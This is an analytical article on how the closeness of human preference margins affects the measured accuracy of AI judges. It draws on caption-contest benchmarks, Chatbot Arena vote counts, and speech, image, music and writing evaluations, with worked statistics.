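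Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, tested how much the choice of measure matters. They fitted simulations to ratings of toxic comments, chatbot safety, offensive language and job-related tweets. In each simulation, one model answered exactly as the crowd did and the other gave distorted answers. They then checked how reliably each measure distinguished the two models. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, write that these tests showed extra items help more when the measure is agreement with the majority, while extra raters help more when it captures the full range of opinion. Pair accuracy measures agreement with the majority.

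### How many votes a small preference needs

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, studied how many votes it takes to tell which of two AI models people prefer. Voters see both models' responses to the same request and choose the better one. Lee's margin is also a vote share's distance from 50%, but for a pair of models instead of a pair of items. The main data came from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote on answers to their own questions, and MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions with human votes. After discarding ties, Lee analysed 34 pairs of models from the Arena, each with at least 200 remaining votes, and 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

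For each pair, Lee repeatedly drew random samples of votes and recorded how often a statistical test detected a preference. The theory predicts that 90% power takes about

number of votes = 2.63 / margin²

A 60% vote share (a margin of 0.10) needs 263 votes, a 55% share needs about 1,050, and a 52% share needs about 6,600.

Most of the Arena comparisons were easy. The median margin was 32 points, which takes 26 votes to detect. Lee attributes this partly to selection, since comparisons with a clear winner tend to attract sustained voting. The difficult pairs are those within 10 points of an even split. Lee also looked for such pairs in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of votes on computer-generated images, and BigCodeArena, where people judge programs after seeing them run. The last column shows the formula's results for the median margins.

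| Source | Comparisons | Within 10 points of even | Their median margin | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 34 | 6 (17.6%) | 7.2 points | about 510 |
| MT-Bench | 15 | 3 (20%) | 3.7 points | about 1,900 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 5,016 | 710 (14.2%) | 4.5 points | about 1,300 |
| BigCodeArena | 66 | 27 (41%) | 4.9 points | about 1,100 |

Lee gives higher figures for the last two, about 1,600 and 1,364, which do not follow from the stated formula. Those two collections also include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, the standard error of a vote share is about 16 percentage points, so chance will have given many true near-ties wide margins. The Arena results are more reliable, although they cover only six pairs of models. Margins there were also stable, with a correlation of 0.93 between those from the first 50 votes and the final ones.

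Getting the direction right takes fewer votes than proving that a preference exists. If 60% of people prefer one model, about 68 votes will put it ahead 95% of the time. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found similar numbers by resampling human votes on 23 system pairs with gaps of at least 0.1. Fifteen pairs needed 25 votes to reach the 95% standard, seven needed 50 and one needed 100.

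Lee's formula also gives the number of pairs it takes to distinguish a judge from a guesser. A judge with a true accuracy of 60% on close pairs has a lead of 0.10 over guessing, so 263 correctly labelled pairs are enough. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the lead shrinks to 0.04 and it takes about 1,640 pairs.

Voters declare ties more often when the models are close. Across the Arena pairs, the correlation between the tie rate and the margin was −0.575. The median tie rate was 11.4% overall, but 21.1% among pairs within 10 points of even. Discarding ties therefore removes a larger share of the votes from close comparisons.

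Lee also recalculated the margins with ties included, first counting each tie as half a vote for each side and then counting every tie against the same model. The 10th-percentile margin, which only a tenth of the pairs fall below, dropped from 13.3 points without ties to 10.5 with half votes and 9.3 with the second method. Lee's estimates of the votes needed rose from 186 to 300 and 385. The 13.3 figure conflicts with the 8.2 points Lee reports elsewhere for the same percentile, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the exact values.

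The apparent increase in votes needed when ties count as half votes is also partly an artefact. Suppose 60 people choose one model, 40 choose the other and 25 declare a tie. Counting ties as half votes reduces the margin from 10 points to 8, which raises the formula's result from 263 votes to 411. But only the 411 includes ties, and the formula doesn't account for half votes varying less than whole ones. With both corrections, either method needs about 330 votes, including ties.

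### Pairs that share items

These calculations treat every result as independent. That assumption is reasonable for the Arena, where almost every vote on a given pair of models concerns a different request. But tests built from crowd ratings often use the same item in many pairs, so their results may not be independent.

A hundred captions can form 4,950 pairs, but all the labels come from just 100 averages. If caption A's average is too high by luck, A may be wrongly labelled the better caption in many pairs. The judge's mistakes also recur across pairs, because a model that fails to identify the joke in A is likely to choose the other caption whenever the crowd prefers A.

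The standard correction, which Lee uses for correlated votes, is

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ (rho) is the average correlation between two results. Each of the 4,950 pairs shares a caption with 196 others. If results that share a caption have a correlation of 0.1 and the rest have none, the 4,950 pairs carry as much information as 240 independent ones. A random 500 of them would already be worth about 168. Adding pairs from the same captions soon stops helping, whereas using all the pairs from 200 captions would double the effective number to about 490.

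The correlation of 0.1 is only an illustration, and the real value will differ between judges and collections. An evaluator can measure how much the score varies without estimating the correlation, by repeatedly drawing random sets of captions instead of random sets of pairs. If a test covers several cartoons, drawing whole cartoons is safer, because a judge that misunderstands a drawing may misjudge every caption written for it.

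## What happened when humour judges were tested on closer pairs?

In 2025, researchers tested language models and human experts on pairs of New Yorker captions, some with a wide gap between their crowd ratings and others with a smaller gap. The best model scored 82.4% on the wide pairs and 63.2% on the closer ones, and every other judge also scored lower on the closer pairs. The ratings are public, so it is possible to estimate how much of the fall came from wrong labels.

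### The contest and its ratings

The New Yorker has run its caption contest weekly since April 25, 2005. Readers send in captions for a cartoon, the editors pick three finalists, and the public chooses the winner, according to Macmillan's *How It All Began*.

In contests 530 to 895, a crowd also rated the captions before the editors chose. According to Zhang and colleagues, the magazine's staff first remove captions that are offensive, contain personal information or make no attempt at humour. Visitors to a website then rate the rest on the three-point scale, and the editors use these ratings to help make their final decision. The published dataset covers 365 contests, with 2.2 million captions and 284,183,913 ratings. An average contest drew about 779,000 ratings, but the number ranged from about 31,000 to 2.2 million, so labels from some contests are based on far more ratings than labels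 from others.

### Editors' finalists and the crowd's favourites

*Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (Hessel, Marasović and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier test built from 704 of the contest's cartoons. One of its tasks, quality ranking, pairs a successful caption with a non-finalist from the same contest. The successful caption is either an official finalist or one that the crowd rated highly. The researchers filtered out obviously poor captions, then reported accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair.

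| Judge | Accuracy on the crowd's favourites | Accuracy on the editors' finalists |
|---|---|---|
| Three people | 83.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4, shown five examples | 73.3% | 68.2% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned | 64.8% | 69.8% |
| T5-11B, fine-tuned on captions without the cartoons | 59.4% | 64.5% |

The people did much better at picking the crowd's favourites than the editors'. On the editors' finalists, even though they could see the cartoons, they scored about the same as T5-11B, a language model that had no information about the cartoons. The wording of a caption evidently gives some clue to what editors like. The human scores are rough, since two of the three people were on the research team and each judged only about 100 pairs. Hessel and colleagues also warn that human accuracy is not an upper limit for models, because tastes vary and no single person produced the labels.

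Researchers still use this task. *Anamnesis* (2026), which presents a method for simulating survey respondents, includes the version with cartoon images among its tests.

### Top-ten captions against captions ranked near 1,000

Zhang and colleagues instead chose pairs by crowd rank, taking one caption from ranks 1–10 and the other from ranks 1000–1009 of the same contest. They tested judges on 200 such pairs. Paid crowd workers scored about 61%, and versions of GPT-4 scored between 60.5% and 67%.

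The team also showed judges all ten captions from each band and asked which group was funnier overall. A former New Yorker cartoon editor scored 94.3%. GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy, using human-written descriptions, rose from 66.5% on single pairs to 77.5% on groups. Comparing groups leaves the average margin unchanged, but misreading one joke matters less when it is one of ten. The crowd workers did not benefit, scoring between 57.5% and 59.2%.

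### The easier and the harder task

*Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap* kept the pairing of captions ranked 1–10 with captions ranked 1000–1009 as its easier task, and added a harder task that paired ranks 30–39 with ranks 300–309. The researchers split 379 contests into 279 for training and 100 for testing. They drew ten random pairs of each kind from each training contest, or 5,580 pairs in all. The reported standard errors for the models imply 1,000 test pairs per task.

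The team fine-tuned GPT-4o by training the existing model further on the training pairs. For each pair, the model received a written description of the cartoon, the two captions and an explanation of each joke by another OpenAI model, o1-preview. It learned to name the caption the crowd preferred. The team had first checked the machine-written cartoon descriptions and found faults in 89 of the 379. One described two snakes, one of them swallowing an animal, as a turtle and a snake. Correcting these faults raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the easier task from 81.3% to 82.4%.

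The team also told models to imagine themselves as a typical reader, a contest winner or the contest's founder, but this had little effect. On 200 of the easier pairs, GPT-4o scored 73.5% without such an instruction and 76.5% with the best of nine instructions, which described a lawyer in her fifties who had grown up with the magazine. On the full test, it scored 67.3% with its best instruction, so the 200 pairs were probably easier than average.

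The full results follow, with standard errors after the ± sign. The prompted models, which were not fine-tuned, also received o1-preview's explanations and five solved examples.

| Judge | Ranks 1–10 v. 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 v. 300–309 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five experts, majority vote | 84% ± 5.2 | 66% ± 6.8 | 18.0 |
| Five experts, average | 78% ± 2.6 | 61.6% ± 3.0 | 16.4 |
| Best expert | 85.3% ± 2.9 | 68% ± 3.8 | 17.3 |
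| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, prompted | 51.8% ± 1.6 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 1.2 |
| o1, prompted | 69% ± 1.5 | 58% ± 1.6 | 11.0 |
| o3-mini, prompted | 60.7% ± 1.5 | 53.2% ± 1.6 | 7.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 65.8% ± 1.5 | 54% ± 1.6 | 11.8 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% ± 1.5 | 53.9% ± 1.6 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned without explanations | 79.4% ± 1.3 | 59.7% ± 1.6 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned with explanations | 82.4% ± 1.2 | 63.2% ± 1.5 | 19.2 |

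The judges with the highest scores on the easier task lost the most points on the harder one, because they started furthest above the 50% expected by chance. Gemini was already close to 50% on the easier task. Half of the fine-tuned models' training pairs were of the harder kind, so a lack of training on such pairs does not explain their drop.

The gaps between judges also shrank. On the easier task, o1 trailed the model fine-tuned without explanations by 10.4 points. On the harder task it trailed by 1.7, which is less than the standard error of the gap, so someone who saw only the harder results could not tell whether the fine-tuned model was better than o1. If each judge had its own random sample of pairs, detecting the first gap with 80% power would take about 270 pairs per judge, and detecting the second about 13,000.

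### Did the model match the experts?

The paper's abstract describes the fine-tuned model as matching world-renowned experts, and the caption of the results table describes it as outperforming the best one. But the best expert scored 2.9 points higher than the model on the easier task and 4.8 points higher on the harder one. The main text correctly describes the model as slightly underperforming Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor and one of the paper's authors.

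The comparison is also much less precise than the model's own scores. The five experts were busy, so the team asked them to judge only one pair per task from each of 50 contests. A majority-vote score on 50 pairs has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. Allowing for sampling error in both scores, the 95% range for the easier task runs from the model being 12 points behind the majority vote to 9 points ahead. For the harder task, it runs from 16 points behind to 11 ahead.

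The experts and the models also judged different pairs. The experts' easier pairs matched the caption ranked first with the one ranked 1,000th, while the models' pairs used any caption from the top ten. The experts' margins were therefore probably a little wider. The experts saw the cartoon itself, while the models worked from a description.

The best expert could not have scored 85.33% by judging 50 pairs once each, because 42 correct answers make 84% and 43 make 86%. The score and its standard error both fit 128 correct answers out of 150, so this expert may have judged each pair three times, or judged more pairs than the others. Picking the highest of five scores also tends to overstate that expert's ability.

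The fine-tuned model scored above the average expert, by 4.4 points on the easier task and 1.6 on the harder. But the standard errors for that average appear to treat five people's answers about the same 50 pairs as 250 independent results, so the true uncertainty is larger. The comparison is also uneven because the researchers trained the model to predict the crowd's choice but asked the experts to pick the funniest caption. An expert whose taste differed from the crowd's would therefore lose points for answering honestly.

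The experts shared some preferences that the labels did not capture. Two experts chosen at random agreed on 77.3% of the easier pairs and 67.7% of the harder ones. If their disagreements with the labels on the harder pairs had been unrelated, two experts with an accuracy of 61.6% would have agreed only about 53% of the time. They may have agreed more often because they had tastes in common that differed from the crowd's, because some labels were wrong, or because some pairs were much harder than others.

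On this evidence, the model is roughly as good as the experts at picking this crowd's favourites. There is too little data to tell whether it is somewhat better or worse.

### From ranks to margins

The two tasks fix the ranks of the captions, but label errors depend on margins, and the same ranks can have very different margins in different contests, partly because the number of entries varies. In *newyorker oogiri caption*, which covers contests 514 to 895, each contest has between about 1,070 and 15,300 captions. Rank 1,000 is close to the bottom of the smallest contest but in the top 7% of the largest.

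Public figures allow only a rough estimate of typical averages at the relevant ranks. In the first ten contests in that dataset, the winning captions' averages range from 1.75 to 2.06, with a mean of 1.88. The top ten captions average 1.82 across all the contests that Zhang and colleagues studied. The best available clue for rank 300 comes from contest 652, where the caption ranked 500th out of 10,025 averaged 1.41, according to NextML's *Caption similarity as measured by NLP tools*. Rank 500 in that contest is the same relative position as rank 300 in a contest of average size.

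The averages at the other two ranks have to be estimated. This estimate assumes that the average falls by the same amount each time the rank doubles, and that the top-ten average of 1.82 is typical of rank 5. The line through 1.82 at rank 5 and 1.41 at rank 300 then gives about 1.64 at rank 30 and 1.29 at rank 1,000.

The numbers of ratings also have to be estimated. Zhang and colleagues' averages imply that in a typical contest, the top 5% of captions collect about 248,000 ratings in total and the bottom half about 257,000. This leaves about 274,000 for the 2,700 captions in the middle, or roughly 100 each. Rank 300 is at the edge of the top 5%, and rank 1,000 is well inside the middle group. Leading captions have many more ratings, and the exact decimals of a caption's average can sometimes be used to work out a minimum. The winner of contest 522 has an average of 1.8973076…, which requires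 at least 4,197 ratings.

| Rank | Typical average rating | Likely number of ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.88 | often 1,000 or more |
| 30 | about 1.64 | several hundred or more |
| 300 | about 1.41 | 100 to several hundred |
| 1,000 | about 1.29 | about 100 |

By these estimates, the typical margin is about 0.53 points on the easier task (1.82 − 1.29) and 0.23 on the harder one (1.64 − 1.41). The first figure is fairly secure, because a caption at rank 1,000 almost certainly has an average between the overall average of 1.21 and the 1.41 estimated for rank 300, which puts the margin between about 0.4 and 0.6. The second figure is less secure, because it depends on the interpolation and on a single contest.

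### How much of the fall could wrong labels explain?

For an observed margin of 0.20 and 100 ratings per caption, the label-error formulas give an error rate of about 2% to 8%, depending on how widely the true margins are spread. The margin and rating count are cautious choices for the harder task, because its estimated margin is slightly wider and its caption from ranks 30–39 usually has more ratings.

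Wrong labels account for something like 1 to 5 points of the fine-tuned model's 19-point fall, from 82.4% on the easier pairs to 63.2% on the harder ones. This estimate assumes that nearly all the labels on the easier pairs were right. If the model's true accuracy had stayed at 82.4%, it would have scored about 81% on the harder pairs with 2% of their labels wrong, and about 77% with 8% wrong.

Wrong labels could explain the whole fall only if about 30% of the labels were wrong. With 100 ratings per caption, that would require a true margin of about 0.05, less than a quarter of the estimate. Even if the typical true margin were only 0.10, about 16% of the labels would be wrong, which would explain about 10 points of the fall. Adaptive sampling makes these calculations less certain, but it usually adds an error of only a few hundredths of a point, too little to explain the whole fall.

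Most of the rest probably comes from the pairs being harder to judge. Thurstone's model gives a rough estimate of this effect. Suppose a judge estimates how much the crowd will like each caption, with the same typical error for every caption. If it is right 82.4% of the time at a margin of 0.53, it should be right about 66% of the time at a margin of 0.23. Allowing for 2% to 8% wrong labels lowers its expected score to between 63% and 65%, close to the fine-tuned model's 63.2%.

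The same calculation predicts about 58% for o1, which matches its score. It overestimates accuracy for prompted GPT-4o (predicted 56% to 57%, scored 53.9%) and for the model fine-tuned without explanations (predicted 62% to 63%, scored 59.7%). The margins are too uncertain for the calculation to rule out other causes, but it does show that a fall of this size is unsurprising for a judge whose ability has not changed.

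Another result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that reliable labels do not guarantee high scores. They trained seven reward models on pairs of captions whose average ratings differed by at least three "standard deviations". This must mean standard errors, because three standard deviations of the individual ratings would often exceed the widest margin possible on a three-point scale. The models were between 72.3% and 74.2% accurate. If the test pairs met the same standard as the training pairs, almost all the labels were right, and the models still misjudged about a quarter of the pairs.

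### Later results

The 2025 scores came from models that have since been replaced, so they do not show what current models can do. Vural, Kukul and colleagues (2026) tested some newer models on both tasks in *Learning to Think Like a Cartoon Captionist*. They also trained their own models, called IRS, to identify what is odd about a cartoon, explain how a caption makes sense of it, and then choose the caption that people prefer.

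| Judge | Ranks 1–10 v. 1000–1009 | Ranks 30–39 v. 300–309 |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 69.05% | 54.57% |
| o4-mini | 60.17% | 51.42% |
| IRS-32B | 62.86% | 53.14% |
| IRS-72B | 62.57% | 50.86% |
| Non-expert participants | 54.70% | 52.27% |
| One expert captionist | 60% | 40% |

None of the models was clearly better than guessing on the harder task. With 350 pairs, the standard error is about 2.7 points, so even o3's score is only 1.7 standard errors above 50%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the pairs came from only 35 cartoons.

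These results are not directly comparable with the 2025 results because Vural and colleagues say only that their pairs are similar to the earlier ones. The expert's scores also deserve little weight. Both are multiples of 20%, which is consistent with the expert having judged only five or ten pairs, and the paper treats them as a qualitative reference.

The paper's headline figure comes from a different task, Hessel and colleagues' quality ranking, on which IRS-72B scored 76.1% and o3 scored 62.9%. But IRS-72B scored only 50.9% on captions from ranks 30–39 and 300–309.

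*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* made the caption task harder by asking models to choose the funniest of ten captions, so random guessing scores 10%. The extra options lower accuracy even if the margins are no closer. Suppose that in every question one caption is better than nine equally good rivals by the same margin. Under Thurstone's model, a judge that scores 67.3% on pairs with that margin would pick the best caption about 23% of the time, and one that scores 82.4% would pick it about 45% of the time. Scores on the two versions therefore need to be converted before they are compared.

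Skill at ranking captions may not extend to other humour. *Comedic Fool's Gold* (2026) describes Jestimator, a small model trained on the contest's ratings, which learned to rank captions from contests it had not seen. But when the researchers used it to score replies in a conversation, it tended to rank them in the opposite order to another model that predicted whether an audience would laugh. The researchers also reviewed the replies themselves and agreed more often with the audience model.

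*Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* takes its humour labels from both editors and crowds, using magazines' picks and readers' upvotes on jokes. Hessel and colleagues note that the contest's voters greatly outnumber its editors, so the crowd's rankings may be a more dependable target.

Using the editors' picks avoids having to decide between two nearly equal averages, but the picks are not independent of the crowd, because the editors consult the ratings before choosing. The picks also don't show how close the decision was, since a finalist gets the same label whether it was an obvious choice or narrowly beat the fourth-best caption.

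## Does accuracy fall with the margin in other kinds of data?

Accuracy falls with the margin in most of the data that researchers have checked. Judges of speech, images, music and chat responses all do worse on close pairs, as the caption judges did. The clearest exception is in creative writing, where a judge did worse at the widest gap than at the next two widest, but on only 53 pairs.

These studies define the margin in different ways. Speech researchers usually subtract one crowd average from another, as with captions. Others use the gap between two scores from the same person, or ask that person how strong their preference is. Some sort pairs by the gap between the judge's own scores, which reflects the judge's confidence rather than the strength of people's preferences.

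### Speech recordings

Speech researchers ask listeners to rate recordings, typically from 1 to 5, and call the average a mean opinion score. Fan and Williamson (2026), in *PrefSQA*, trained a model to pick the better-sounding of two recordings. They tested it on pairs from two public collections, NISQA, which has speech with the distortions of phone and internet calls, and SOMOS, which has computer-generated speech. They counted the recording with the higher average as the correct answer and dropped only exact ties. The model's accuracy was 83.8% on NISQA. On SOMOS it was 73.2% for pairs with the same words and 74.7% for pairs with different words.

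They sorted the pairs by margin into bins 0.1 points wide and calculated an error rate for each bin, so that bins with many pairs would not dominate. After this adjustment, half of the errors came from margins below about 0.43 points on NISQA and 0.33 on SOMOS.

Either wrong labels or harder comparisons could have produced that pattern. Fan and Williamson also built pairs that help separate these explanations. They added background noise to clean speech and labelled the recording with relatively less noise as the better one. Nobody rated these recordings, so the labels have no sampling error. The noise levels within a pair differed by 0.5 to 10 decibels, with every difference in that range equally likely. Half of the model's errors came from differences below 1.4 decibels when the two recordings had the same speech, and below 2.1 decibels when they did not. If the error rate had been the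 same at every difference, half of the errors would have come from differences below about 5 decibels. Close pairs were therefore harder for the model even when the labels were exact. However, the labels follow a physical measurement, and a listener might not notice a difference of half a decibel.

The simulated pairs also separated the models better. Three models that scored within about 1 point of one another on NISQA were spread over 10 points on the simulated pairs with the same speech. Fan and Williamson attribute the small gaps on NISQA to noisy labels. Label noise does shrink the differences between judges, but the two datasets also test different skills, so noise may not be the whole explanation.

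Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Scores to Preferences*, found the same pattern in a larger test of 9,240 pairs from six collections. Every model did poorly when the averages were very close and very well when they were far apart. The best model scored 80.0% overall.

*URGENT-PK* (2025) checked the labels against direct comparisons. Five people compared pairs of recordings that already had average ratings from eight listeners. The paper reports how often people chose the recording with the higher average, and how often its models agreed with people's choices. Each row of the table covers 20 pairs.

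| Difference in average rating | Higher average matched the direct choice | Model trained from scratch | Model built on an existing quality predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.4 | 70% | 75% | 80% |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 80% | 55% | 65% |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | 95% | 85% | 90% |
| 1.2 to 1.6 | 100% | 85% | 95% |
| 1.6 to 2.0 | 100% | 95% | 100% |

Among the closest pairs, the average ratings and the direct choices disagreed 30% of the time. Not all of those disagreements are label errors, because five people can also get a close pair wrong. Both models did worse in the second row than in the first, but this is weak evidence of a real dip. The larger fall, from 75% to 55%, is a difference of only four pairs. Both models judged the same recordings, so a few awkward pairs would have lowered both scores.

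### One person's preferences

An average score can hide disagreement between people. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) avoids this by predicting how individual people will score AI-generated images. The margin is the difference between the scores one person gives two images on a continuous scale.

The study's model was right on 66.3% of pairs for people it had not seen in training. The researchers then discarded pairs whose two scores from the same person differed by less than a minimum, which they gradually raised. Accuracy climbed to nearly 80%, and the model's lead over its closest rival, which started at 64.3%, widened slightly. Every label came from the person whose preference the model was predicting, so disagreement between people cannot explain the rise. A person's own inconsistency may explain some of it. Someone who scores two images on a continuous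 scale will rarely give them the same number, so the scores record a preference even when the person has none.

Chat responses provide an older example. When Meta developed its Llama 2 models, annotators chose the better of two responses and also said how much better it was. *Llama 2* (2023) reports the accuracy of a reward model for safety at each strength of preference:

| Annotator's preference | Accuracy |
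|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% |
| Better | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 55.3% |

The model's overall accuracy was 64.5%, lower than its accuracy on pairs where one response was only slightly better, so the test must have contained many near-ties. If even a tenth of the pairs were in the strongest-preference category, at least 39% must have been in the near-tie category. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how the model did when annotators had a clear preference.

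### Research proposals scored by experts

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether language models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Each label is based on one expert's scores instead of a crowd's.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 prompts. Four researchers from a group of ten gave each proposal an overall score from 1, for a typical machine-written idea, to 5, for work at the level of a full-time safety researcher. They also rated their confidence on each prompt as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. This let Baig and colleagues check each researcher's preferences against those of the other pair, who had not heard the discussion.

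Before the discussions, researchers agreed with these held-out colleagues 53% of the time, little better than chance. Agreement was 68% for revised scores given with strong confidence. Pooling two opinions does not seem to explain the gain, because averaging the partners' original scores gave only 57%.

Agreement rose again when Baig and colleagues required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores. For proposals written for the same prompt, agreement rose from 68% to 83%, but the number of pairs fell from 58 to 18. For proposals written for different prompts, it rose from 64% to 79%, and the number of comparisons fell from 830 to 135. Often no held-out researcher had scored both proposals in a different-prompt comparison, so the team compared one person's score for the first with a separately drawn score for the second.

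These figures understate the contrast between narrow and wide gaps, because the unfiltered sets include the wide pairs. Scores are whole numbers, so every pair that the filter removed had a gap of exactly one point. Agreement on those pairs is about 61% in both sets. The 83% comes from only 18 pairs and could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 96%. The different-prompt result is based on more pairs, although many of them share a proposal.

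A wide gap helped only when the researcher was confident and had discussed the proposals. The next table shows agreement on proposals written for different prompts.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion: gap of 1 or more | Before discussion: gap of 2 or more | After discussion: gap of 1 or more | After discussion: gap of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 49% | 48% | 49% | 48% |
| Medium | 51% | 52% | 51% | 56% |
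| Strong | 54% | 59% | 64% | 79% |

When confidence was weak, a two-point gap predicted other researchers' preferences no better than chance. One person's scores can be far apart even if the field as a whole has no preference.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which the same researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence on both after discussion. This left 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

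The team estimates human agreement with these labels at 77%, based on the 85 pairs for which the held-out scores showed a preference. Removing different surplus pairs would have given an estimate between 70% and 82%. A more conventional measure, which requires that the same held-out person scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 pairs.

The held-out researchers' 77% is below the noise ceiling because they make mistakes too. If they and the labels were equally reliable and erred independently, each would match the prevailing view about 87% of the time, so a perfect judge would score about 87% on average.

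### How language models scored on the proposals

The best of the 19 models, Anthropic's Fable 5, scored 60%. With 92 pairs, the standard error is about 5 points. If 19 models guessed independently, the top score would be about 60% on average, and the 19 real scores average 52%. Fable 5 may still have some skill, since its score rose from 48% to 60% with more reasoning effort. But most of the models were close to guessing even on pairs that an expert had scored at least two points apart, so a wide margin does not make a pair easy for a judge that lacks the relevant skill. *TASTE* shows that people agree more as the gap widens, but it does not show whether the models' accuracy also rises, because the published results omit their accuracy on one-point gaps.

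Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs of proposals written for different prompts. This seems to imply that it got only 4 of the other 18 pairs right, or 22%, because 60% of all 92 pairs is about 55 correct answers and 69% of 74 is about 51.

The paper's appendix gives higher figures for those 18 pairs, 31% with the prompt shown and 47% with it hidden. The subtraction gives too low a figure because the 69% comes only from the version that showed the prompts, while the 60% combines both versions. With the prompts hidden, Fable 5 scored 61% on the 74 different-prompt pairs. Averaged across the two versions, it scored 65% on those pairs and 39% on the 18, which together give 60%.

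A score of 39% on the 18 same-prompt pairs is compatible with guessing. People did not find these pairs harder, since held-out researchers agreed with 82% of the labels on them and 76% of the labels on the other pairs. Baig and colleagues argue that the models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered the prompt, despite instructions not to. Hiding the prompt raised the average accuracy of five leading models by 17 points on the same-prompt pairs and left it unchanged on the rest. Both groups had the same minimum gap, so the margin probably had little to do with the difference in the models' scores.

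Baig and colleagues also separated pairs by whether most of the held-out comparisons supported the label.

| Held-out comparisons | Pairs | Fable 5 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most supported the label | 63 | 64% | 57% |
| Most opposed the label | 16 | 56% | 56% |
| Evenly split | 6 | 50% | 83% |
| No preference available | 7 | 43% | 57% |

If most of the 16 contested labels were wrong, a good judge should have scored below 50% on them. Neither model scored that low, but 56% is only nine pairs out of 16. Fable 5 scored 8 points lower on the contested pairs than on the supported ones, but that difference has a standard error of about 14 points, so the sample is too small to show whether the contested labels are worse.

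Wide and close pairs often differ in more than their margins, as the effect of the prompts shows. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) changes only the margins. Its researchers trained models to learn a known set of scores, then a second set that kept the items in the same order but spaced their scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins. The models ordered items much more accurately with the second set, especially when they had little training data, and accuracy improved most on the pairs that had originally been closest. With more data, the difference in accuracy shrank, because a well-trained model can order even close pairs correctly.

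### Gaps in the judge's own scores

In *ReFigBench*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2026) had AI agents redraw 1,000 scientific figures as editable slides. The language model GPT-5.4 scored each slide out of 100. People compared pairs of slides without knowing which agent had made them, and chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-5.4's scores agreed with 72% of the 2,990 choices that weren't ties.

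Fan and colleagues then grouped the choices by the gap between the judge's two scores. They did this once with scores from a single run and once with the average of three runs.

| Gap between the judge's scores | Agreement, one run | Agreement, average of three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 points | 46.7% | 53.2% |
| 2 to 5 points | 58.2% | 60.7% |
| 5 to 10 points | 70.2% | 75.7% |
| 10 points or more | 87.0% | 90.9% |

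This resembles the pattern in the caption results, but the margin here is the judge's own rather than the crowd's. Every judge faces the same close pairs when the crowd's margin defines them, whereas the judge's own margin depends on how it scores each item. For example, a model that misses a joke may give two captions nearly equal scores even though the crowd strongly prefers one.

Accuracy can rise with the judge's margin even if the crowd's margin never changes. Suppose every pair has the same true margin m, and the gap in the judge's scores is m plus an error that follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. When that gap has size g, the judge has picked the better item with probability

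P(judge is right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2mg/σ²))

If m equals σ, the judge is right 84% of the time overall, but 55% of the time when its gap is 0.1σ, 88% when the gap is σ and 98% when it is 2σ. All the pairs are equally close, and the wide gaps are the ones where the judge's error happened to be in the right direction.

If a judge agrees with human raters more often when its own margin is larger, its confidence is informative. This is useful in practice because anyone can calculate the judge's margin without collecting human ratings. The margin is less useful for comparing judges, because each judge would have a different set of close pairs.

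The ReFigBench annotators agreed with one another only 59% of the time, averaged over easier and harder pairs. The judge's 87% covers only the pairs on which it saw the largest differences, so the two figures do not show that the judge is more reliable than a person.

The result is similar for music. In *TuneJury*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model to predict which of two clips people would prefer. The model was 70.9% accurate on 2,035 test pairs. Its accuracy was about 46% where the scores it gave the two clips were closest and about 97% where they were furthest apart.

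Kim and colleagues' data also provide some evidence about human margins. In one source, SongEval, professional musicians rated songs on five aspects of quality, and Kim and colleagues kept only pairs whose average ratings differed by at least half a point. The model scored 90.8% on these pairs. It scored 67.4% on AIME, which contains crowd workers' direct choices and had no such filter. Familiarity with the sources does not explain the difference, because models trained without the source they were tested on still scored 81.5% on SongEval and 62.5% on AIME. But the two sources also differ in their music and in who judged it, so the filter may account for only part of the gap.

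### Two apparent exceptions

*STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) compares a language model's judgments of persuasive arguments with people's. It estimated the gap between arguments from the model's own earlier comparisons, and scored the model's agreement with people relative to that of a human judging the same arguments. This score fell slightly as the gap grew. People agreed with one another more when the gap was large, which raised the standard the model had to meet. The model's accuracy itself was higher on pairs where people agreed more strongly.

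The creative-writing result is harder to explain away. In *Elo-Evolve*, Zhao, Zhen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-14B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, to choose the better of two texts. Two experts had scored each text from 1 to 5, and a third had resolved their disagreements. The last column of the table shows what Thurstone's model, fitted to all four results, predicts for a judge of constant ability.

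| Gap in expert scores | Pairs | Accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288 | 55.1% | 55% |
| 2 | 209 | 63.5% | 59% |
| 3 | 125 | 64.4% | 63% |
| 4 | 53 | 56.2% | 68% |

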